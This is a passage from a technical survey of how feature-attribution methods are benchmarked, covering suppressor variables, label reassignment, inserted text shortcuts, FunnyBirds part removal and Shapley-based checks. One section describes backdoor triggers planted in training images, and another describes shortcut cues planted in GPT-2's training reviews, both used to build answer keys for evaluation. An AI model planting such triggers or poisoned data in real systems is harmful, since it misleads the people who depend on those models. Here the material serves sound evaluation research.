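So far, a method has counted as correct if it reports what the model uses. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that this standard does not serve most of the purposes people want explanations for. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on signs of the disease, and a scientist may want to find which genes are related to it. Both will assume that a highlighted feature carries information about the target, the quantity the model predicts.

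Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a requirement, the statistical association property. A method must give non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They consider this necessary for an explanation to serve such purposes, but not sufficient.

The requirement matters because accurate models often need features that have no such association. In one of their examples, the target Y and a second feature X₂ are independent, and the first feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. A model can recover Y exactly by adding the two features. For example, if Y is 1 and X₂ is 5, then X₁ is −4 and the sum is 1. X₂ alone contains no information about Y, but the model needs it to cancel the −X₂ term in X₁.

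Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable. For instance, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model can use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Similarly, background pixels in a photograph can show how bright the lighting was and help a model correct the object's appearance.

A noisier example shows how much a suppressor can help. The target is 1 or −1, X₁ is the target plus noise with variance 0.8, and X₂ is pure noise with variance 0.5. If the two noises have a correlation of 0.8, the best model that uses X₁ alone is right 86.8 per cent of the time, and the best linear model that uses both is right 96.9 per cent of the time. The second model's weights on X₁ and X₂ are almost equal in size, at 0.70 and −0.71.

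An answer key based on association would mark only X₁, but no model could exceed 86.8 per cent accuracy without X₂. Higher accuracy therefore shows that the model also uses X₂, which the key omits. Unlike a watermark that predicts the label, X₂ is not a shortcut.

Haufe and colleagues list many methods that give importance to suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, LRP and SHAP. In the first example, the gradient is 1 for both features, so its mass accuracy is 0.5 against a key that marks only X₁. Another method, Pattern, relates the model's output to each feature separately. The output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, so Pattern gives X₂ no importance and scores 1. If the key instead marked the features that the model uses, the gradient would score 1 for both precision and recall, while Pattern would miss one of the two features.

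Attribution methods score higher for marking X₂ on tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy, because the model does worse without X₂. This result is correct if the question is what the model needs for its prediction, though Haufe and colleagues consider it a fault of the tests.

Whether the model "uses" X₂ depends on the kind of change considered. Changing X₂ from 5 to 6 in the input while leaving X₁ at −4 changes the output from 1 to 2. If X₂ had been 6 when the data were generated, X₁ would have been −5 and the output would still be 1. Haufe and colleagues emphasise the second kind of change, which matters for judging whether a decision depends on a person's age or sex. A hiring model might have a weight on sex only to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

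The two-feature example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works the same way, with a second feature that contains only the disturbance in the first. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already argued that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target, even if it influences the model. Under this criterion, a benchmark designer can determine which features are important from the data alone.

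A weakness of the requirement is that it judges each feature separately. In one *XAI-TRIS* task, every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign. A pixel in either shape is equally likely to be brighter or darker in both classes, so on its own it has no association with the label. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out any attribution to the shapes, even though they alone determine the class. *XAI-TRIS* avoids this by also accepting features that the designer linked to the label by construction.

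Suppressors can also be informative when combined with other features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, such as X₁, which depends on both Y and X₂. Once the collider's value is known, each cause gives information about the other. In the first example, knowing only that X₁ = −4 leaves open whether Y is 1 or −1, but also knowing that X₂ = 5 determines Y. It is therefore debatable whether an explanation of the prediction should leave X₂ out.

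Haufe and colleagues accept that explanations can be correct in more than one sense. A developer who wants to remove unused features from a model needs to know which ones it uses, while a scientist needs to know which features are related to the target. Scoring explanations against the data is reasonable for the scientist's purpose but not for the developer's.

### Whose fault is a low score?

Even someone who accepts the data as the standard can't tell from a low score whether the model or the method caused it. In the 400-pixel example, A scored 0.4 because the model used only the edge object. Suppose instead that the model uses both objects but a faulty method finds only the one at the edge. Its map is identical to A's and gets the same scores on every measure, even though the fault now lies with the method.

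High scores are just as ambiguous. B scores 1 whether the model uses the whole mask or only a quarter of it, so a fault in the method can hide the model's failure to use the whole mask.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* draws the same conclusion about benchmarks that take their ground truth from the data. Nobody has shown that the model learned that ground truth, so an error can't be blamed on the explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that inspecting a surprising heatmap can't show whether the explanation method failed or exposed a real fault in the model.

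Running every method on the same model does not solve the problem, because A and B explained the same model and the benchmark still put them in the wrong order. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that supplies a trained model for each task, so that everyone tests their methods under the same conditions. Any difference between two scores must then come from the methods, but the ranking can still be wrong.

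According to the platform's description, a model should ideally learn only the designed patterns, but real models also use suppressors. The evidence given for this use of suppressors is the models' explanations. It is circular in the same way as the evidence in Fontanesi and colleagues' study of graph networks.

### Evaluating the model and the method together

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much a score can change when only the model changes. They trained a convolutional network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays, explained it with GradCAM, and used radiologists' outlines of each condition as the answer key. They then trained the network further in two ways, one that rewarded it when the GradCAM map fell inside the outline and one that rewarded it when the map fell outside.

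The classification measure was the area under the curve (AUC), as in the cat and dog experiment. The hit rate is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline.

| Condition | Version of the network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | Map rewarded inside outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | Map rewarded outside outline | 0.83 | 0.03 |
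| Widened central chest area | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Widened central chest area | Map rewarded inside outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Widened central chest area | Map rewarded outside outline | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For the second condition, the two altered networks classified equally well, but GradCAM's hit rate was 0.93 for one and zero for the other. GradCAM's score on a benchmark would therefore depend on which of the two networks the benchmark used.

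Nobody measured which parts of the X-ray the networks used, so the hit rates can't show whether the altered networks used different parts. The extra training acted directly on the GradCAM maps, and a network might change its map without changing what it relies on. In that case, GradCAM would be misleading for at least one of the networks.

Baniecki and colleagues propose evaluating the model and the attribution method as a single system. They train one version of the model so that its explanations match the mask and another so that its explanations avoid it. They subtract the second version's mass or rank accuracy from the first's and average the difference over the test images. A large average difference means that retraining the model can greatly change its explanations.

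They applied this to 12 combinations of three network types and four attribution methods. The largest difference in rank accuracy was 0.243, for an image transformer called Swin-ViT explained by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The two versions had almost the same AUC, 0.724 and 0.723, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference. However, they trained each model from only one random seed. The extra training also worked poorly with LRP, so the small differences for LRP may not mean that its explanations are stable.

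This evaluation is useful to a hospital that plans to use a particular model with a particular method, because it tests the combination that doctors will see. It is less useful for choosing a faithful method, because method B would give the same map for both versions of the model, so the difference would be zero and it would appear perfectly robust.

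## Data that force a model to use the inserted feature

An attribution method may score low on a benchmark because the network ignored all of the marked features. Zhou and colleagues rule this out while still using trained networks. They alter a dataset so that no model can reach high accuracy without using a feature they inserted, then score attribution methods only on networks that reach high accuracy.

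Their running example is a set of X-ray images in which a model has to detect cancer. Adding a watermark to every cancer image would not force the model to use the watermark, because the model could still recognise the disease. They therefore weaken the connection between the images and the labels before inserting anything.

### Randomising the labels

In a step they call label reassignment, Zhou and colleagues keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. At r = 0.9, a tenth of the cancer images are labelled "healthy" and a tenth of the healthy images are labelled "cancer". The flips are random, so nothing in an image shows whether its label was flipped. A model that diagnoses cancer perfectly will agree with the new labels 90 per cent of the time, and no model can have a higher expected accuracy on new images.

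The ceiling also holds when an image doesn't fully determine its original label. If the visible evidence gives an image a probability η of having the original label "cancer", the probability that its new label is "cancer" is

rη + (1 − r)(1 − η),

which always lies between r and 1 − r. The best guess for any image is therefore right with probability at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 for every η, so the image contains no information about its new label. At r = 0.1 a model can reach 90 per cent by always giving the opposite of the diagnosis, which is why the ceiling is the larger of r and 1 − r. With more than two classes, a table gives the probability of turning each label into each other label, and the largest entry in the table is the ceiling.

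They then make a local change to the image that depends on the new label, such as adding a watermark whenever the new label is "cancer". A model that uses the watermark can now reach 100 per cent accuracy, but one that ignores it still cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r). A network whose true accuracy is above this ceiling must use the watermark. The designer chooses the ceiling here, whereas in the earlier six-feature example the rule behind the data fixed it for each feature.

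### The chance of a lucky score

A finite test set only estimates a network's true accuracy, so a network that ignores the watermark could exceed the ceiling by luck. Zhou and colleagues bound the probability of this with the binomial distribution. Their image experiments use 200 test images, of which a network must classify at least 190 correctly to reach 95 per cent. If it is right on each image with probability p\*, the chance of that is

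Σ C(200, n) · p\*ⁿ · (1 − p\*)²⁰⁰⁻ⁿ, summed from n = 190 to n = 200.

At r = 0.5, p\* is 0.5 and the chance of getting at least 190 images right is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which rules out luck. At r = 0.9, the network would get 180 right on average, and the chance of at least 190 is about 0.008. That is good evidence for a single network, but among 100 networks that all ignored the watermark, we would expect about one to pass. A larger test set solves this problem, because with 2,000 images the chance of reaching 95 per cent at r = 0.9 is below 10⁻¹⁴.

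The calculation assumes that nobody used the test labels to choose the network. Picking the best of many training checkpoints by test accuracy would make a lucky score more likely.

### Why the key covers every possible insertion

The proof also shows where the answer key must lie. Pixels that no insertion can change look the same whatever the new label is, so they cannot by themselves take a model above the ceiling. A model that exceeds the ceiling must therefore use pixels that at least one insertion can change. Zhou and colleagues define an insertion's effective region as the pixels it changes, and use the union of all these regions as the key for every image.

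An answer key that covered only the region altered in a given image would be too small, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence, as in the paper's example of watermarks at the top and bottom edges. In the paper's experiments, only one class receives a watermark, so in images of the other class the key marks where a watermark could have been.

The watermark in these experiments is a short text placed at random inside a rectangle. This enlarges the key further, because the key must cover the whole rectangle even though the text fills only part of it. A faithful attribution might highlight only the letters and so have low recall. For images, Zhou and colleagues therefore use relevance mass accuracy instead, computed on absolute attribution values.

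### What the tests found in 2021

For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected bird photographs and trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network, on pairs of similar species. They used r = 0.5, which makes the species useless for predicting the label, and altered the images of one class only. Each network had to learn one of five changes: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels or a text watermark. Of 100 training runs, 70 exceeded 95 per cent test accuracy, and the evaluation included only these networks.

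They expected a faithful method to put nearly all of its attribution inside the key, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with about 40 per cent for random scores. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, hides parts of an image to see what changes, and it is easier to hide a watermark than to create one.

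Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each change was while keeping its region the same. SHAP gave more attribution to more visible watermarks, but the other combinations of method and change showed no consistent trend. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use attribution methods to find subtle artefacts, since people can often spot the obvious ones without help.

In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1. Every network exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, but as r rises, high accuracy becomes weaker evidence that a network uses the insertion. At r = 1 it is no evidence, because the original features alone allow perfect accuracy. For these runs, the researchers used the Shapley value to set a minimum share of attribution for the inserted region, which is 1.5 − r for a perfect network. At r = 1 the minimum is one half, even though a perfect network could ignore the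 insertion, so a correct attribution of zero would fall below the minimum. This happens because the calculation gives an insertion full credit whenever it matches the label perfectly, whether or not the network responds to it. Zhou and colleagues call this implication counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

They also tested attention, a component of many language networks that gives each word a weight. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network exceeded 97 per cent accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Across 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention.

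This result is evidence against treating attention weights as attributions, but it doesn't show that the network computed its answer mainly from words other than the articles. The network processed each review in both directions before applying attention, so its internal values for the word "beer" could already contain information about a nearby article. A review also contains many articles that all indicate the same answer, and any one of them is enough to determine it.

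Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text using only those words, did much better on the same reviews. Nearly all selected articles with close to the best possible precision and recall. But when Zhou and colleagues made only half of each review's articles informative, some models also selected the uninformative ones.

### What accuracy above the ceiling leaves open

Accuracy is an average, so it cannot show whether the network used the insertion on one particular image. It does imply a minimum share of images. Let q be the share on which the content of the inserted region can change the predicted label. On the remaining images the prediction depends only on the rest of the picture, so its accuracy there is at most p\*. Overall accuracy p is then at most q + (1 − q)p\*, which gives

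q ≥ (p − p\*)/(1 − p\*).

A true accuracy of 95 per cent therefore requires q to be at least 0.9 when r = 0.5, but only 0.5 when r = 0.9. In the second case, the insertion might have no effect on the predicted label for half of the images.

The proof also doesn't show which pixels inside the region the network uses. The watermark is the letters "IMG" followed by four random digits, and a network could recognise it by the letters alone. If it does, a method that wrongly highlights the digits scores as well as one that correctly highlights the letters, because the key covers the whole rectangle.

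The network may also use pixels outside the region. Zhou and colleagues write that features there "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance", but this is true only of those features on their own. If half of the photographs have a uniform brightness of 0.5 and the other half 0.7, and the insertion darkens the centre by 0.2, then a centre at 0.5 could belong to an unaltered dim photograph or an altered bright one. Half of all images are ambiguous in this way, so a network that uses only the centre can classify at most 75 per cent of images correctly, while one that compares the centre with the edges can classify them all correctly.

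The edges in this example are a suppressor in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so a faithful attribution would highlight them and score lower for it. Real photographs contain other clues, such as the gradual shading of the darkened area, so the networks may not have needed the edges. But high accuracy doesn't rule out that they used them, so part of SHAP's missing 31 per cent could be correct.

Features outside the region can also change a network's scores without improving its accuracy. If the watermark adds 5 points to one class's score and the bird's shape adds or subtracts half a point, the watermark always decides the label, but the network still uses the bird. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a network with less than perfect accuracy may be "distracted" by such features, but argue that the effect is small because the network makes errors on at most 5 per cent of images. That error rate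 limits how often distraction can change a correct label to a wrong one, but not how much it can change the scores.

### The objection in AttributionLab

Zhang and colleagues list the work of Zhou and colleagues among studies that do not guarantee that the network uses the intended features. They cite the Rashomon effect and give the example of a network that might recognise a square by its corners.

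The charge is wrong about label reassignment if it means that a highly accurate network might ignore the insertion altogether. The Rashomon effect concerns models with similar accuracy, and at r = 0.5 every model that ignores the insertion has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, far below the models that reach 95 per cent. Training failed to produce a network with 95 per cent accuracy in 30 per cent of the runs, but the accuracy test excludes those networks from the benchmark.

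Zhang and colleagues, however, require the network to use all of the designed features and nothing else. By that standard they are right, because some networks above the ceiling read only the letters of a watermark and others compare the centre of an image with its edges. Label reassignment proves that the network uses something in the region. This is enough to fault a method that finds nothing there on images where the insertion matters, but not to rank methods that highlight different parts of the region or to determine exactly how much attribution belongs outside it.

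### Shortcuts inserted into text

Randomising every label at r = 0.5 also leaves the network nothing to learn except the insertion, which makes the task unlike most real ones. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, keep the original task and add a second one. They enlarge a set of film reviews or online comments by 20 per cent with altered copies of its texts. Each copy contains invented tokens (words that occur nowhere in the original data) that determine its label.

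The label follows one of three rules. In the simplest, a text containing the token #0 gets the label 0, and a text containing #1 gets the label 1. In the token-in-context rule, #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token also appears in the text. In the ordered-pair rule, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Before scoring any attributions, Bastings and colleagues ran two checks on a test set of only altered texts. A network trained on the mixed data should score close to 100 per cent, and one trained only on the original data should score 50 per cent. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The networks trained on the mixed data had mean accuracies of 99.91 and 99.95 per cent, and those trained only on the original data all scored 50 per cent. Adding the altered texts lowered accuracy on the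 original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

Choosing the tokens at random has the same effect as label reassignment at r = 0.5, because the new label is unrelated to the rest of the text. The accuracy ceiling without the tokens is therefore 50 per cent by design, and the result from the network trained on the original data merely confirms it. In a balanced set of reviews, the inserted label also contradicts the reviewer's opinion about half the time. A network that is nearly always right must let the tokens override the opinion, even if words such as "wonderful" still affect its output. The main measure allows for such small effects because it is only the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is one or two depending on the rule.

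The table shows this share for a set of short film-review sentences. "Gradient" here means the length of the gradient vector for each token, and integrated gradients starts from a zero vector.

| Network | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
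| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient was the best of these methods for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, so a ranking from one network may not apply to another. The details of a method also mattered, since averaging the components of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length cut the share to about 0.4. Each network was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the ranking depends on the random seed.

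The checks are weaker evidence for rules with two tokens. Every text in the altered test set for the token-in-context rule contains the context token, so a network that ignored it and read only #0 or #1 would still score 100 per cent. Bastings and colleagues discourage this by inserting one of the rule's tokens into some of the original training texts without changing the label. But neither check measures whether the network learned to ignore a token that appears alone.

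The gap affects how to read the LSTM's results. With k = 2, a faithful method would score a share of 0.50 if the network used only one of the two tokens. LIME's 0.84 suggests that the LSTM responded to both tokens in many texts, but that evidence comes from another attribution method. Testing the network on texts with #0 or #1 but no context token would settle whether it had learned the rule.

### Weaker cues

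Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier work with inserted shortcuts, including that of Bastings and colleagues, covers only extreme cases. They trained GPT-2, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using actors' names as cues. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The rest of the review still predicted the label, so they could not tell from overall accuracy whether the model used the names. To find out, they put different names into the same test reviews and compared the results.

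When 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained a cue, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1 to 54.3 per cent if they named the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9 to 33.4 per cent if they named the "positive" actor. When 1 per cent contained a cue, the model misclassified every review in which the name contradicted the opinion. A cue that appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the reviews and was right 80 per cent of the time still reduced accuracy by 4 per cent.

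This design measures how strongly a model uses a cue, whereas an accuracy ceiling only shows that the model uses it. It also shows why a benchmark should not treat a weak cue as decisive in every text. At 0.3 per cent, many reviews kept their predicted label despite the contradictory name, though the name may still have changed the model's confidence. Eshuijs and colleagues avoid assuming that the cue is always decisive by comparing the attribution for a cue name with that for a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method separated the two better than integrated gradients did.

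*UNMASK* (2026) looks for cues already in the data. It takes training texts that contain a suspected cue but whose true label contradicts it, and measures how often the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue. If this happens significantly more often than in texts without the cue, the cue is tested again with altered texts. This second test is necessary because natural cues, unlike cues inserted at random, may be correlated with other features of the text. For example, reviews that mention a famous actor may also use more enthusiastic language, which could explain the extra positive predictions.

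The tabular tests in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) reverse the usual design by making a dummy feature that was uninformative during training correlate with the target at test time. The model cannot have learned this correlation, so an attribution method that highlights the feature may be responding to the test data instead of the model. But a trained model can keep a small weight on an uninformative feature, just as the networks of Clark and colleagues responded to watermarks they had never seen in training. Some attribution to the dummy feature could therefore be correct.

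### Triggers and pairs of images

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use a technique from computer security called a backdoor. They add a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and relabel those images as a chosen target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns up to 100 per cent of images with the trigger to the target class.

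Each test image has two versions that differ only in the trigger. If the network's prediction changes from "cat" to the target class when the trigger is added, the trigger must have caused the change in that image. Label reassignment supports only a claim about the average, so the paired images are stronger evidence about single predictions.

Yang and colleagues claim that their design lets them attribute the change in prediction entirely to the trigger. That is correct for the trigger as a whole, but the network may respond to only part of it. If so, a method that faithfully highlights only that part would score poorly on trigger recall, their measure of the share of the trigger's pixels that a method highlights. Another of their measures is how far the prediction returns to normal when the highlighted pixels are replaced with those of the clean image. This doesn't require the network to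 use every pixel of the trigger, but it relies on predictions for images with a partly erased trigger, which Yang and colleagues concede may differ slightly from the training data.

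## Measuring use by intervening on the trained model

Yang and colleagues found out what a trigger does to a network by comparing its outputs on two images that differ only in the trigger. A benchmark can make the same comparison for every part of an input and use the results as its answer key, which then comes from the trained model instead of the rule behind the data. For a model f, an input x and a part S, the importance of S is

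g = f(x) − f(x without S).

Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 8 for a complete bird, 5 when the beak is missing and 7.5 when the tail is missing. Each part's importance is the drop in score when it is removed, so the beak has an importance of 3 and the tail 0.5. The model doesn't need to be accurate, because importance measures only how its score changes. Designed data are still useful, since cutting a beak out of a photograph leaves a hole, while a rendering program can redraw the bird without a beak.

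### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, the set of rendered birds that Domeniconi and colleagues later used as a second check. Each bird has a neutral body and five removable parts, with 4 designs of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 chosen at random serve as the classes. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images have random background objects, lighting and viewpoints.

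A network that had seen only complete birds might respond erratically to one without a beak. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed zero to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. An incomplete bird can fit several classes, so the training target gives equal probability to every class that has all the remaining parts. If only the wings and feet remain and three classes share them, each class gets a probability of one third.

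This training makes incomplete birds familiar, but it may also lead a network to use more parts than it would if trained only on complete birds. To do well on a bird with only its feet left, the network has to learn what the feet indicate, even if it could ignore them on complete birds.

Hesse and colleagues also checked whether their networks used anything outside the bird. They removed the background objects one at a time and counted an object as unimportant if removing it lowered the score for the correct class by less than 5 per cent. In all but one type of network, at least 99 per cent of the objects were unimportant. In the exception, a B-cos network, which is a type designed to be easier to explain, 87 per cent were unimportant.

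Their main test of faithfulness ranks the five parts twice, by attribution and by how far the class score falls when each part is missing. A faithfulness score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0.5 means they are unrelated, and 0 means one reverses the other. The table shows the results for three attribution methods on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. RISE, one of the three methods, hides random areas of an image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

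| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GradCAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

RISE's score of 0.79 was the highest among all the combinations of method and network that Hesse and colleagues tested, and a score of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. They suggest that the methods may be unable to convey relative importance, or that an attribution map may be too simple to describe the network.

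One of their other tests still takes its answer key from the data. It lists every set of parts that is enough to identify a class and compares the attribution with the set it overlaps most. If the 50 classes are a random draw, the tail and wings alone should identify about 40 per cent of them. An attribution method could therefore get full marks for highlighting the tail and wings of a bird that the network recognised by its beak, eyes and feet.

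### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three classes that had differed from others only in colour. To make time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded each point's distance from the bird's centre, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 values. They removed parts from the original image and then retraced the outline.

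Their table has three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 when

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

A table has no parts to remove, so the intervention lowers one feature by a single step and records the change in output.

The three models classified their data with F1 scores of 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for the table. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the lower scores don't invalidate the key, because it describes the model's behaviour. This is an advantage, since a key taken from the data would poorly describe a model that makes so many errors on time series.

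They tested nine methods, but not every method on every kind of data. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the output and a reference output backwards through the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling. T-SHAP, which they count as two methods, computes Shapley values for windows of a time series. LORE builds a local set of rules around the input. The table gives their similarity score, which takes the smaller of the attribution and the true importance for each feature, then adds these values up. If the attributions and the true importances are each shares that sum to 1, identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0.

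| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The ranking of methods on silhouettes depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest similarity, but it scores 0.93 on a measure of how well a method separates important from unimportant pixels. The gradient scores 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background. Both methods found the bird but divided the importance wrongly among its parts.

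### When one cue backs up another

Removing one part at a time misses cues that can substitute for each other, like the two marks in the earlier defect detector example. If a model outputs 1 when cue A or cue B is present and 0 otherwise, removing one cue from an input that contains both leaves the output at 1, so each cue has an importance of 0.

The Shapley value is different because it averages each cue's effect over both orders in which the cues can be added. Adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same is true of B. The table compares this model with one that needs both cues and one that uses only A.

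| Model's rule | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both cues are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Removing cues both singly and jointly distinguishes all three rules. Single removals alone can't distinguish a backup from an unused cue, and Shapley values can't distinguish the first rule from the second.

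Backups are common in FunnyBirds because the 50 classes use few of the possible combinations of parts. If the classes are drawn at random, about six in seven have a combination of beak, eyes, feet and wings that no other class has. A bird from such a class can still be identified without its tail, so its training target stays the same. Removing one of the other four parts instead leaves the class identifiable even more often. A perfectly trained network would give many birds the same class probabilities after any single part is removed.

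Hesse and colleagues measure the class score before the network converts it into a probability. This score can fall even when the probability hardly changes, but training does little to control the size of these falls, so their order may be partly accidental. This could be another reason for the low rank correlations. They also penalise attributions to parts whose removal lowers the score by less than 5 per cent, so they would penalise a correct attribution to two parts that can substitute for each other.

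They acknowledge that their key assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. They defend this by arguing that explanations have to simplify, that earlier deletion tests make the same assumption, and that most attribution maps also score each feature separately. The last argument is only partly convincing. A map can't express "either A or B", but it can give both cues a positive score, and a key based on single removals would count that as an error.

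FunnyBirds can already be used to measure joint effects. Each bird has five parts, so keeping or removing each part gives only 2⁵ = 32 versions, and the training images include birds with any number of parts missing. A benchmark maker could render all 32 versions and calculate exact Shapley values. With 20 parts, this would take more than a million versions.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes a check that takes less computation. The check replaces a feature in the actual input with values from random rows of a table, and also puts the feature's actual value into random rows. In one example, the output is 1 if either of two features exceeds 0.5, and random rows have an average output of 0.75. When both features exceed 0.5 in the actual input, replacing the first changes nothing, but putting its actual value into random rows raises their average output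 to 1, an effect of 0.25. A feature the model doesn't use would have no effect either way.

Oh then puts every feature except the first into the random rows. In this example, those features also raise the average output to 1, so Oh labels the first feature "redundant". If the output instead requires both features to be high and only the first one is, the first two checks again give 0 and 0.25. But here the other features lower the average output from 0.25 to 0, so Oh labels the first feature "gated", because the low second feature blocks its effect. On trained models, the procedure correctly identified 74 per cent of redundant cases and 76 per cent of gated ones.

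When one feature was a near-copy of another, Oh's trained models relied mainly on one of the two. With XGBoost, a library for boosted decision trees, the procedure labelled the copy inactive in 72 per cent of cases. In those cases, a mask that marked both features as used would have been wrong about the model, unless the copy had an effect too small to pass Oh's threshold.

### Inputs unlike the training data

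Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a hand-set network suggest that unfamiliar inputs can distort tests based on removal. FunnyBirds avoids most of this problem by training on incomplete birds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues claim that their altered inputs also stay within the training distribution, which is convincing for the table. Its three features have 101 possible values each, which allows about 1.03 million different rows. The training set has about 4 million rows, so lowering a feature by one step usually produces a row that is already in it.

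The claim is weaker for silhouettes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues removed a part by setting its pixels to the background value. Removing an eye this way leaves a hole in the head, whereas a bird rendered without eyes would have a solid head. Unless the training silhouettes have similar holes, the network is responding partly to an unfamiliar shape, as with the dog-shaped holes that Zhou and colleagues criticised.

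In the time series, removing a part of the bird can also shift the points that come after it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the bird's original centre when they retrace the outline, to make each point in the sequence refer to the same place on the bird. This keeps the distances comparable, but it doesn't prevent the shift. If a tail takes up 200 points of the outline and the body behind it only 40, removing the tail moves every later point forward by 160 places. The change in output could come from this shift as well as from the missing tail, although a model that detects patterns anywhere in a sequence may not be very sensitive to it.

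In tables with correlated columns, replacing a value with one from a random row can create an unrealistic combination. Choosing the replacement from similar rows avoids this but, as Oh notes, measures something different. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of it. Rows with the same x₂ also have the same x₁, so the replacement changes nothing, and x₁ appears unimportant even though it determines the output. On California house-price data, the two methods gave feature rankings that correlated at only 0.47 to 0.58. Oh recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

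### Whether the key favours some methods

An attribution method that removed the same parts and measured the same drop in output would score perfectly on any of these benchmarks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that many attribution methods use their formula, but they don't discuss whether this makes the comparison unfair. Hesse and colleagues defend interventions by arguing that an explanation should approximate the model's causal structure, which interventions can reveal. That justifies intervening, but a method that uses the same intervention as the answer key will also miss whatever that intervention misses, and its perfect score would hide this.

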